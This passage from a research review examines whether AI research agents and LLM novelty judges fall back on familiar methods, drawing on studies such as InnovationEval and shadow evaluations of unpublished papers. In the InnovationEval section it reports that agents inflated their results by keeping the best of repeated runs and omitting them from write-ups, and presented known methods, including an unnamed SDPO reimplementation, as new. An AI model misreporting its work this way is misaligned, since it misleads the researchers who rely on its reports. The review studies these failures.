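Agents that carry out their ideas can learn from the results and change direction, unlike agents that write a one-off proposal. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released *A Society of AI Scientists* in November 2026, and Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents shared a preprint server, exchanged around 9,500 messages and wrote 936 studies. In most of the studies, they trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion weights.

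In one comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance, but 2.01 higher for experimental rigour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) therefore described the agents' research as more rigorous than human work. However, Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a set procedure for replicating results. Between the other 34 laboratories' studies and the human preprints, there was no significant difference.

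A second comparison gave a much larger gap. Continual learning, which is about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, was the agents' biggest topic. Ahmad and colleagues compared the 125 core agent studies on it with 166 papers accepted at major conferences:

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
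| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

In most of their studies, the agents built a test environment and diagnosed a problem in it, but did not go beyond the diagnosis. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

Conference referees select for the two qualities measured in the table, so the human percentages are bound to be high. The agents worked under different incentives, because their community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of their studies reported support for the main hypothesis. The comparison with preprints is less affected by this selection but relies on two language models to recognise novelty. A fair estimate of the gap probably lies between 0.39 points, which is barely noticeable, and the much larger gap in the table.

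The agents' habit here was also quite different from the one Chen and colleagues found. Models that received a handful of abstracts kept proposing methods for combining them, while agents that had computers and got credit for null results produced diagnoses and few methods. Both outputs were narrow in different ways, which suggests that the task and the incentives determine much of the pattern.

### Ways to widen the range

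Asking for novelty is clearly not enough, since all of Tang and Yang's frameworks did so. Tang and Yang ran no version without the request, so nobody knows how much it contributed. More specific requests may work better. Ibrahim and colleagues asked models to stand out from other likely responses. They also tried having a model name five broad directions and then divide 150 requests evenly among them. Combining the two techniques gave the best balance of variety, automatic quality scores and cost. But the tasks were stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, and most tests of verbalized sampling used similar tasks, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would carry over to research.

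Giving the model more to read has mixed effects. In Tang and Yang's data, the frameworks with a search tool moved farther from the seed papers than Zero-shot did, but their breadth barely changed. Chen and colleagues replaced the abstracts with the models' own summaries of the full papers. The number of bridges out of 1,000 ideas rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

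Longer reasoning made the same two models narrower. With thinking mode switched on, the share of bridges rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The entropy of Qwen3-8B's opportunities fell from 0.658 to 0.481. But *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), a survey of 6,749 scientists, reports that reasoning models explore a wider range of hypotheses than other models do. The two results can both be true, because Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within a model and counted types of contribution, while Evans compared different models and looked at the hypotheses themselves. A model that thinks for longer might apply one template to a greater variety of subjects.

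Using several systems widens the range of ideas a little. In Tang and Yang's data, two ideas from different frameworks had an average distance of 0.572, compared with 0.554 for two ideas from the same framework. This difference closes about 40% of the gap between same-framework ideas and human papers. Letting agents interact can undo such gains. In controlled trials within the 936-agent project, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring.

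Coordination works better when its purpose is to keep ideas apart. Xu and colleagues had a model write a set of candidate ideas for each of 95 AI researchers, based on a detailed profile of the person's past work. Their program then assigned one idea per researcher, each time choosing the available pair with the highest value of

A(r, d) − λ × (similarity of d to the closest idea already assigned)

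where A(r, d) is a model's rating of how well idea d suits researcher r, and λ sets the penalty for overlap. Compared with giving everyone their best-rated idea, this lowered the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the suitability score. Because the program selects for low similarity, some improvement was guaranteed. The low cost was not, and it suggests that each researcher had several candidates of nearly equal merit. The program never gave one researcher an idea written for another. In a pilot study with 24 people, ideas scored 0.765 for their intended recipient and only 0.594 on average for everyone else, so shuffling ideas around a community would be an expensive way to diversify it.

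Analogy brings in material from outside the field. The analogy method that Shen and colleagues tested raised the Vendi score by 90% to 173% over two simpler requests, making 150 solutions equivalent to about 16 distinct ones instead of six or eight. Human judges considered its solutions more novel than those from a plain request for ideas from other fields in 78% of comparisons. The judges considered its solutions a reasonable approach to the problem 67% of the time. When Shen and colleagues implemented one promising solution for each of four biomedical problems, the results matched or beat established methods on at least some measures. An idea taken from chess, where a piece's value depends on its square, improved predictions about short strands of DNA and RNA.

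The crudest remedy for narrow ideas is to combine concepts at random. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, revived a medieval device with rotating discs of concepts. Their version has three discs, which hold themes, domains and methods from 7,483 conference papers and allow about 374 million combinations. A program picks one item from each disc, and a language model turns the combination into a research idea. A title might combine "emergent", "theory of mind" and "variational inference".

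Zhao and colleagues compared the titles of 100 random ideas with those of 93 ideas that Si, Yang and Hashimoto had selected for quality. Distinct words made up 41% of all words in the random titles and 29% in the selected ones. But relevance, measured as overlap in wording with papers accepted at a later conference, was only 0.05 for the random titles, compared with 0.28 for the selected ones. Using only the most popular items raised relevance only to 0.11 and reduced diversity to 0.21, the lowest of any method tested. Random words produce varied titles, so this is weak evidence of varied thinking. A low relevance score could mean either that an idea is nonsense or that it is ahead of its time.

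Random selection can break a model's tendency to choose popular combinations, but everything on the discs still comes from published papers. A machine of this kind built in early 2011 would have had convolutional networks on its method disc and could have paired them with large-scale image recognition immediately, but dropout would not have been on any disc. Zhao and colleagues found that they could break 99.5% of real paper titles down into items on their discs, yet a model given only those items produced something close to the original title just 16.4% of the time. They also report that the discs leave out altogether ideas that deny something the field commonly believes.

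## Do models fall back on familiar methods when they must choose or invent one?

Researchers who already have a question also ask language models how to investigate it, including which systems to test and how to measure success. The model must then choose an existing method, or invent one if none is good enough. A preference for popular methods could affect both tasks. But inventing a method also requires experiments, and a model can fail at those for reasons unrelated to that preference.

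### Choosing among known methods

Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, used a language model to extract the research question from each of 1,000 recent computer-science papers. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 only the question, asked how to study it, and compared the answers with the paper's experiments. The papers used an effective number of 1,232 machine-learning models, compared with only 59 to 96 in the three language models' suggestions.

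An effective number is the number of equally common items that would give the same degree of variety. If item i has share pᵢ, one common formula is

1 / Σ pᵢ²

If four models each account for 25% of mentions, the effective number of models is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the effective number falls to about 1.9, although a simple count still gives four. Another common formula, based on entropy, gives 2.6 because it gives rare items more weight. A low figure can mean that an adviser named few models, or that it named a few far more often than the rest.

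Some of the drop would probably occur with any adviser. A paper that introduces a new model usually tests it, and nobody could recommend that model from the research question alone. Recent papers may also use models that appeared after an adviser's training ended. Both effects would remove models that occur in only one paper. Carlon and colleagues found that the share of such one-off models, from academic and miscellaneous sources, was 23 to 24 percentage points lower in the suggestions than in the papers. But the share of academic and community models that several papers reuse was 4 to 6 points higher. So the advisers favoured names that recur in the literature, rather than avoiding academic work in general.

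The advisers differed most from the papers in their choice of model provider, the company or group behind a model. On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, this mismatch was three to five times larger than for any other feature, such as task type or evaluation metric. The advisers' preferences also resembled one another more than they resembled the papers, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.68 between advisers and 0.33 to 0.56 between an adviser and the papers. A second adviser would therefore correct little of the first one's bias.

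Several checks confirmed that the advisers' suggestions depended on the question. But Carlon and colleagues collected only first suggestions, with minimal instructions, and did not test whether those suggestions would work worse than the authors' choices. A widely used model is often the better comparison because other researchers have already published results for it.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), 11 language models chose which papers to cite from a set of candidates. Of the candidates, 2.5% were cited by all 11 models and 19% by none. If the models had chosen independently at their usual rates, the chance of all 11 citing a given paper would have been about five in a million. Some agreement is natural because some papers are more relevant than others, so experts also chose from the same abstracts for comparison. Their choices had a correlation of only 0.19 with the models'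 shared preferences, or less than 4% of variance in common.

The human estimate is noisy, and one annotator supplied much of the data, though excluding that person did not change the result. The models seem to share a preference that the abstracts alone do not explain. They might recognise famous papers from their training, or they might all favour a certain style of abstract. Either would produce the same agreement, so the agreement is not evidence that they prefer highly cited work.

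### A test with a hidden answer

Testing whether a model can invent a method is harder, because the evaluator needs one that is known to work but that the model has never read about. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, built such a test, called InnovationEval. The hidden answer was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The two agents tested, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper.

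Each agent had to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. It had 3,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of computing on one graphics processor, and no internet access. It did not have to rediscover SDPO, since any new technique with an equally large gain would have been a success. The result is a share of the human gain:

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

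On a generous reading, Sol's method reached 35%. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, the share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If chance alone varies a run's score with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method has no effect. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores, but Sol's write-up left out the reruns and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

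Both write-ups also presented familiar material as new. They described their mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged existing work, although the models' reasoning showed that they had started from that work. Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. The transcripts are better evidence of reliance on known methods than a comparison of finished ideas would be, because they show where the ideas came from. They also show why a model's claim to novelty is unreliable.

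The 15% figure does not show how the agents compare with typical human researchers. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked, and nobody knows how many human teams spent a similar amount of computing time on techniques that failed to beat the baseline. A fair comparison would give several human teams the same baseline, budget and deadline, and keep the SDPO paper from them too. The test also used only one target method, so it cannot show whether the agents would do better in another part of machine learning. Owen and Bye note that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

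### When the model already has the answer

While Epoch AI was preparing the results, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. The test could therefore no longer measure invention, but it became a useful test of the rest of the research work once a model has the idea.

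Astra achieved the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO when describing its method, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, but that change contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also reran Fable 5 with the text of the SDPO paper, but none of these runs matched the original result.

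An agent that falls short even with the paper already has the idea, so some of the failure must lie in execution, such as writing the code correctly, choosing settings and interpreting early results. Astra's higher score suggests that knowing the method helped, but Astra was also a newer model than Sol, so the comparison does not show how much of Sol's shortfall came from lacking the idea.

### Two unpublished research questions

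Unlike InnovationEval, much research has no score to raise, and researchers must also decide what evidence would settle the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. They then asked people who had written the paper, and had spent months on the same question, to review the agent's work as if for a leading conference.

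Kirgis and colleagues did this for two papers. The question in one was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The task in the other was to create an alarm for TabPFN and similar networks, which make predictions about tables of data and can become inaccurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they received. The alarm had to work without the correct answers and exploit something specific to this kind of network.

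The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments, and web access. The study gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. For originality alone, it gave them 3 and 2 out of 4.

The agents did the engineering without much trouble. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They also proposed reasonable hypotheses, which reviewers of both papers said resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The agents started having trouble when they had to decide which hypotheses to keep.

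In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit to an approach too quickly, so they barred the agents from writing during the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The personality agent still committed early. It planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but stopped exploring after five hours, when it had tested one method and seen some basic positive results. It aimed to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but an early test found no such effect. It then devoted most of its effort to confirming the negative result on more models.

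That early test was weak. David Africa, one of the reviewers, thought the small, hand-written training sets largely explained the missing effect, because such behaviour is hard to produce even under good conditions. The agent had also picked its five main traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting typical words. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so that measure could make the method look more effective than it was. Near the end, during the extension, the agent did try a new method in a nine-hour test, which failed.

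The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but never resumed the search. Instead, it argued that no alarm of the required kind could beat methods that ignore the network's inner workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy. But he also wrote that, in his experience, the internal signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent was probably right to drop them, but it should not have concluded that nothing else could work.

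The agent then offered a simpler alarm that used only the network's predictions. Nguyen could not tell from the paper exactly how it worked, but depending on the reading, it was either identical to one published method or part of another. This is a clear example of an agent trying and failing to invent something, then returning to what was already in the literature.

### How weak tests produce conventional results

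Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the agents began with their most ambitious and novel hypothesis. The agents tested each hypothesis on too little data and dropped it at the first bad result, so they ended up with their weakest approach. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones.

An agent can fall back on conventional ideas even if it has no preference for them. Suppose it has three sound ideas and tries them in order from the boldest to the most conventional, stopping when an experiment detects an effect. If the experiments are so small that each has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the agent will keep the boldest idea 30% of the time and the next one 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). It will reach the most conventional idea the other 49% of the time. With better experiments, it would usually stop at the boldest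 idea. If it instead tried the ideas in random order, each would be equally likely to come last.

Feedback did little to change the agents' direction. Over about fifteen rounds, an AI reviewer they consulted never recommended acceptance and identified many of the flaws the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money does not explain why they never started over.

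### Missing ideas, dropped ideas and poor execution

An agent's failure to produce a good new method could have three explanations. It may never have proposed an unfamiliar idea that would work, it may have proposed one and dropped it, or it may have pursued one and executed it badly. An outsider who reads only the final paper could mistake any of these for conservatism. The transcripts and reviews make it possible to separate them to some extent:

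| Run | Ideas available to the agent | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on InnovationEval | Variations on known methods | No strong new idea |
| Fable 5 on InnovationEval | A mechanism that did little | No strong new idea |
| GPT-6 Astra on InnovationEval | SDPO, probably from memory | Incomplete execution |
| Fable 5.1 on InnovationEval | SDPO, probably from memory | Dropped it after negative experiments |
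| Fable 5 with the SDPO paper | SDPO | Fell short despite having the method |
| Opus 4.8 on personality | Hypotheses like the authors' own | Weak experiments, then early rejection |
| Opus 4.8 on TabPFN | Six approaches, probably unworkable | Stopped looking for others |

All three explanations have some support, and they are hard to distinguish because one failure often leads to another. Fable 5.1 is the clearest case of a dropped idea, since the SDPO paper had already shown that the method works. But the agent dropped it because its own results were negative, which suggests that it had implemented or tested the method badly. The personality agent also abandoned its main hypothesis after a poor experiment, but nobody knows whether a better experiment would have supported it.

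Sol's run on InnovationEval, in which the model's reasoning led back to known methods, is the strongest evidence for a lack of unfamiliar ideas. The shadow evaluations are more ambiguous. If the agents' hypotheses resembled the experts' early approaches, the agents began where competent researchers begin. But training in the field also makes those approaches obvious, and the experts needed months of further work to reach their final papers. The TabPFN agent stopped before the stage where it would have needed a less obvious idea.

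The shadow evaluation's 24 co-authors did not agree on the cause of the failure either. Some described it as a lack of creativity, and others as poor reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", where the agent became stuck on its early conclusions. Each explanation implies a different remedy. More varied ideas, for example, would not have helped the personality agent much if it had tested them all on the same small datasets.

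A better scaffold, the software and instructions that give a model tools and keep it on task, might help. Cong Lu, a co-creator of the AI Scientist framework, thought a stricter scaffold would easily fix some of the failures, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test one properly. It explored for longer than the Opus agent but still made no novel contribution. This result weakens Lu's objection but does not refute it, because Kirgis and colleagues spent less time refining the second scaffold.

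The small sample is a more serious limitation. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But their main complaints were about small datasets, circular measures and unsupported conclusions, which would be flaws under any approach. The agents also had to submit a paper rather than report that they had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim.

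### Fast progress without new methods

Agents can speed up well-specified research without inventing much. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6.

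The result was different when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task that depends on judgement. Its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent speeding up a script gets immediate feedback on every attempt, but there is no automatic score to show that a new evaluation is worth having.

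Agents can beat the first ideas of experienced people when they have a clear score and many attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods to reduce unwanted behaviour, such as flattery and deception, in small language models. For seven types of behaviour, they also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. However, only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The best of their roughly 150 scored attempts will also look somewhat better than it is, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

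Chen, Wen and Kirchner sorted the agents' proposed methods into families and found that their variety stayed roughly flat or declined slightly as scores rose. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results. On tasks like these, a narrow search through familiar families of methods may be enough to raise scores.

The agents could also move away from familiar methods when the selection rule required it. In two additional runs, an agent could use a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Filtering by novelty ratings is bound to raise these scores, but the default methods already scored slightly higher than the human ones, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the more novel methods sometimes performed better. If the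 ratings are sound, these agents could find unfamiliar methods but seldom used them because the task didn't reward novelty.

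## How can novelty be judged when the judge learned from the same literature?

The novelty scores in that last experiment came from a language model that had learned what counts as new from much the same papers as the agents it rated. A novelty judge is any person or model that decides whether an idea is new relative to earlier work. Developers of idea-generating systems often use a language model as the judge because it can read thousands of proposals in the time an expert needs to read a few.

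A judge that learned from the same literature as the generator may share its gaps as well as its knowledge. If the generator reproduces a published idea and neither recognises it, the judge wrongly passes it as new. The judge can also wrongly reject a new idea as implausible because it conflicts with what the literature treats as settled.

### The cost of shared blind spots

Suppose a generator produces 100 ideas, 30 of which are already published, and the judge passes all 70 new ones. If the judge fails to recognize 30% of the published ideas, it passes 9 of them, and 11% of the ideas it passes are already published. A judge that shares the generator's blind spots might miss 80%, in which case it passes 24 published ideas and the share rises to 26%. This judge also approves 94 ideas instead of 79, which makes the generator look more original.

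False rejections remove the unusual ideas. If 5 of the 70 new ideas break with the field's assumptions, and the judge rejects 60% of those 5 and 10% of the other 65, the unusual ideas' share of the surviving new ideas falls from 7% to about 3%. Telling the judge to be stricter would reduce false passes but increase false rejections.

A second judge helps only as far as its errors differ from those of the first. If each judge misses a share p of the published ideas, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

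p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each judge lets through 30% of published ideas (p = 0.3), two judges with independent errors would both let through 2.7 of the 30 published ideas on average. That number would rise to 9 if their errors were identical, and to about 6 if their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (ρ = 0.56).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured that correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models had to say which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is roughly

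n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so these three carried about as much evidence as 1.4 judges. A panel of ten judges built from five smaller open models had a lower correlation, 0.21, and was worth about 3.5.

Faults in the answer key could explain part of this. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, every judge is marked wrong for answering those items correctly, and the judges' other mistakes are independent. At 92% measured accuracy, the faulty answers alone would produce a correlation of about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of automated judge, but its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as an overly literal reading of the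 instructions. These studies make shared blind spots plausible, but none tested judgements of scientific novelty.

### Old ideas in new words

Novelty checks sometimes pass research ideas that aren't new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 language-technology researchers to assume that machine-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 proposals newly generated with the system from Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024). In that system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the proposals, searched a database for similar papers and discarded any proposal that matched one. This check removed only about 1% of them.

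The experts judged that 24% of the documents copied an existing method or borrowed a large part of one without credit, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases in which those authors could not be reached. One proposal from the 2024 study matched an earlier paper's method step by step, except that it described a "resonance graph" in place of a weighted adjacency matrix. The expert reviewers in that study had not noticed the match.

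People who expect copying will find more of it, and in four cases a source paper's author lowered an expert's score by two or more points out of five. The experts also had no human-written proposals to search in the same way, so we don't know how much unacknowledged reuse they would have found in the work of PhD students.

Gupta and Pruthi then measured how often automated judges miss a copy. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and tested two models as detectors:

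| What the judge had | GPT-4o missed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 11% | 11% |
| A literature search tool | 32% | 49% |
| Only its memory | 67% | 99% |

The miss rates of 30% and 80% in the invented example are therefore realistic for models of that generation. Both judges could usually recognise a copy once they had the original, so the main difficulty was finding it. Better search might help more than a judge with different training. GPT-4o did far better from memory than Claude, probably because it had written the disguised versions itself. A judge that shares the generator's memory may therefore recognise some sources that another judge would miss. Because every item in this test was a copy, the results don't show how often the judges would have mistaken an original idea for a copy.

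### Verdicts that change with the wording

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested three Claude models and three GPT models as judges of novelty, using ideas from submissions to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract every passage in which a human reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. An idea counted as novel if it came from an accepted paper in the top tenth of its area and most reviewers praised its originality while none disputed it. Less novel ideas had to meet the opposite conditions. The test included 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas, according to *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a summary from Ai2, where several of the researchers work.

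In a second test, Sternlicht and colleagues compared the same 154 novel ideas with 154 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single step, given only the research area. They assumed that each generated idea was less novel than its human counterpart. They then changed one feature of the judging process at a time and had the judges assess ideas both singly and in pairs.

Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included a generated idea, switching to the second prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50% with ties counted as wrong, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. An edit that didn't hurt one judge's accuracy could sharply lower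 another's, so a prompt validated on one model may fail on another.

The usual remedies did little. Lowering the reasoning effort reduced scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them. Showing the judge five related abstracts significantly improved only some models' scores, and never by more than 16 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, was given maximum reasoning and unlimited web searches. It cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with just the five abstracts and scored 11 points lower. Two purpose-built novelty checkers scored lower than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

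Retrieved papers could lead a judge to reject a novel idea or accept an unoriginal one. In one case, a judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but rejected it after seeing a separate paper on each. In another, a judge had rated a generated idea as a loose assembly of known parts, then called it novel because none of the five retrieved abstracts matched the whole. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) used a judge to compare 26 pairs, each containing the human authors' next version of an idea and a model's quick rewrite. From the text alone, the judge rated the human version more novel in 19 pairs and the model's in 3. When a program ran a more structured search, checking each claim of novelty against earlier papers, the margin narrowed to 13 to 9.

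It is unclear how much of this comes from shared training, since a judge can be unstable whatever it learned from. The instability can be shown without correct labels, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right. Claims about accuracy on generated ideas, however, depend on the assumption that those ideas are less novel than the human ones. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, 25 of which the best judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time, which supports the assumption but does not validate every label.

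If a judge had the generator's blind spots, the Claude judges should have struggled most with ideas written by Claude. When the judges assessed ideas one at a time, the scores showed the opposite. These are F1 scores out of 100, which account for both wrongly passed and wrongly rejected ideas:

| Judge | Human ideas only | Generated ideas as the less novel group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 |
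| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 |

All three Claude judges gained about 8 points, and the GPT judges gained at most 4. But in paired judgement, judges generally did worse when one idea came from a model. This could reflect a prior shared by the judge and generator, or a liking for the way models present ideas. Isolating the effect of training would require varying how much of the literature the judge and generator have in common.

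The labels also leave out the ideas that matter most for studying paradigm conservatism. An idea counted as novel only if reviewers recognised its novelty and rated the paper highly, so a proposal that broke with the field's assumptions and divided its reviewers would not be in the data.

### Do automated judges mark down unusual work?

*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) compared reviewers' scores with a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors. Both people and models tended to give disruptive work lower scores, but the correlation was stronger for the model gpt-oss-120b (−0.21) than for human reviewers (−0.09). The models also tended to give conventional work higher scores (correlations of 0.05 to 0.15), while human reviewers tended to give it lower ones (−0.13). These correlations are weak, and disruptive papers may have had other faults,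 but the results suggest that the models favor familiar work.

Other comparisons suggest that models have trouble recognising exceptional papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), model reviewers could tell accepted from rejected papers, but none reproduced the human distinction between accepted papers and the few chosen for a talk. OpenAI and Claude models gave the papers chosen for talks comparatively low ratings. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of submission and found that model reviewers preferred papers written by models, while human reviewers did not. The model reviewers also repeatedly gave low scores to some human-written papers that people considered valuable.

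Part of the problem is that models avoid extreme scores. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that judges mostly chose 3 or 4 on a five-level novelty scale and looked for something new even in ideas that had nothing new. Such a judge overrates old ideas and underrates radical ones. More knowledge of the literature may not fix this. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) estimated novelty from a model's internal activity while it was reasoning and gave the model that estimate before it answered. This improved its judgements by 22.3%, which suggests that the model had useful information that its verdicts did not reflect.

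### What 6,749 scientists preferred

Human judges also learned from the same literature, and they have careers invested in it. In the survey by Bao, Evans and colleagues, 26 models proposed hypotheses based on the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. The scientists who wrote the preprints returned 25,139 sets of ratings of these proposals, each covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

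Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. After adjusting for the other three ratings, an idea that was 0.1 more similar scored about 0.13 points higher on willingness to adopt (a coefficient of 1.28), compared with 0.31 points for one extra point of probability and 0.12 for one extra point of novelty. Scientists also rated the more similar ideas as less novel but more likely to be true. The higher truth ratings may not reflect bias, because the scientists' own hypotheses came from papers in which they had already tested them.

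Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research agent built on o4-mini received the same rating instructions, and no correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.35, or about 12% of the variance. When Bao and colleagues used the models' separate scores to decide which of two ideas was more novel, the resulting choices matched the scientist's only 30% to 43% of the time, largely because the scores were so alike.

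Asking the models to compare the two ideas directly raised their agreement with the scientists to between 53% and 61%. The best automated judge therefore agreed with the scientists as often as two reviewers of conference submissions agreed with each other on which submission was better (61%), though the tasks were different. Its answers also changed when the question was reworded in a logically equivalent way.

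Versions of the open model Qwen3-14B trained on the scientists' ratings did better, reaching 69% on novelty in biology and 64% in social science. Training on expert ratings can therefore correct some of a model's errors, but it teaches the model what today's experts consider new. A judge trained on the ratings of image-recognition researchers in early 2011 might have closely reproduced their doubts about neural networks.

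### The missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis predicts no effect, relationship or difference. The human authors in the survey seldom proposed one, and every model did so even less often, including agents that could search the web. The literature contains few examples for models to learn from. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. A judge trained on the same literature is unlikely to notice that null hypotheses are missing.

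Bao and colleagues also looked for changes in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science published between 2010 and 2025. The share of abstracts without any null claim was falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then rose sharply in both fields, more so in medicine. The average medical paper moved away from the field's 2010 position more quickly. The spread of topics in medicine widened, then narrowed.

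The timing is suggestive, but the analysis doesn't compare papers written with language models to papers written without them. Its measure of AI use detects AI as a topic or method, so it would miss a doctor's use of ChatGPT to edit an abstract. Such editing could remove a sentence about a null result without changing the research. The pandemic also changed what medical researchers studied during these years. An accompanying simulation produced a loss of knowledge, but its starting assumptions were that AI makes errors more similar and suppresses null results.

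### Ideas that did worse when carried out

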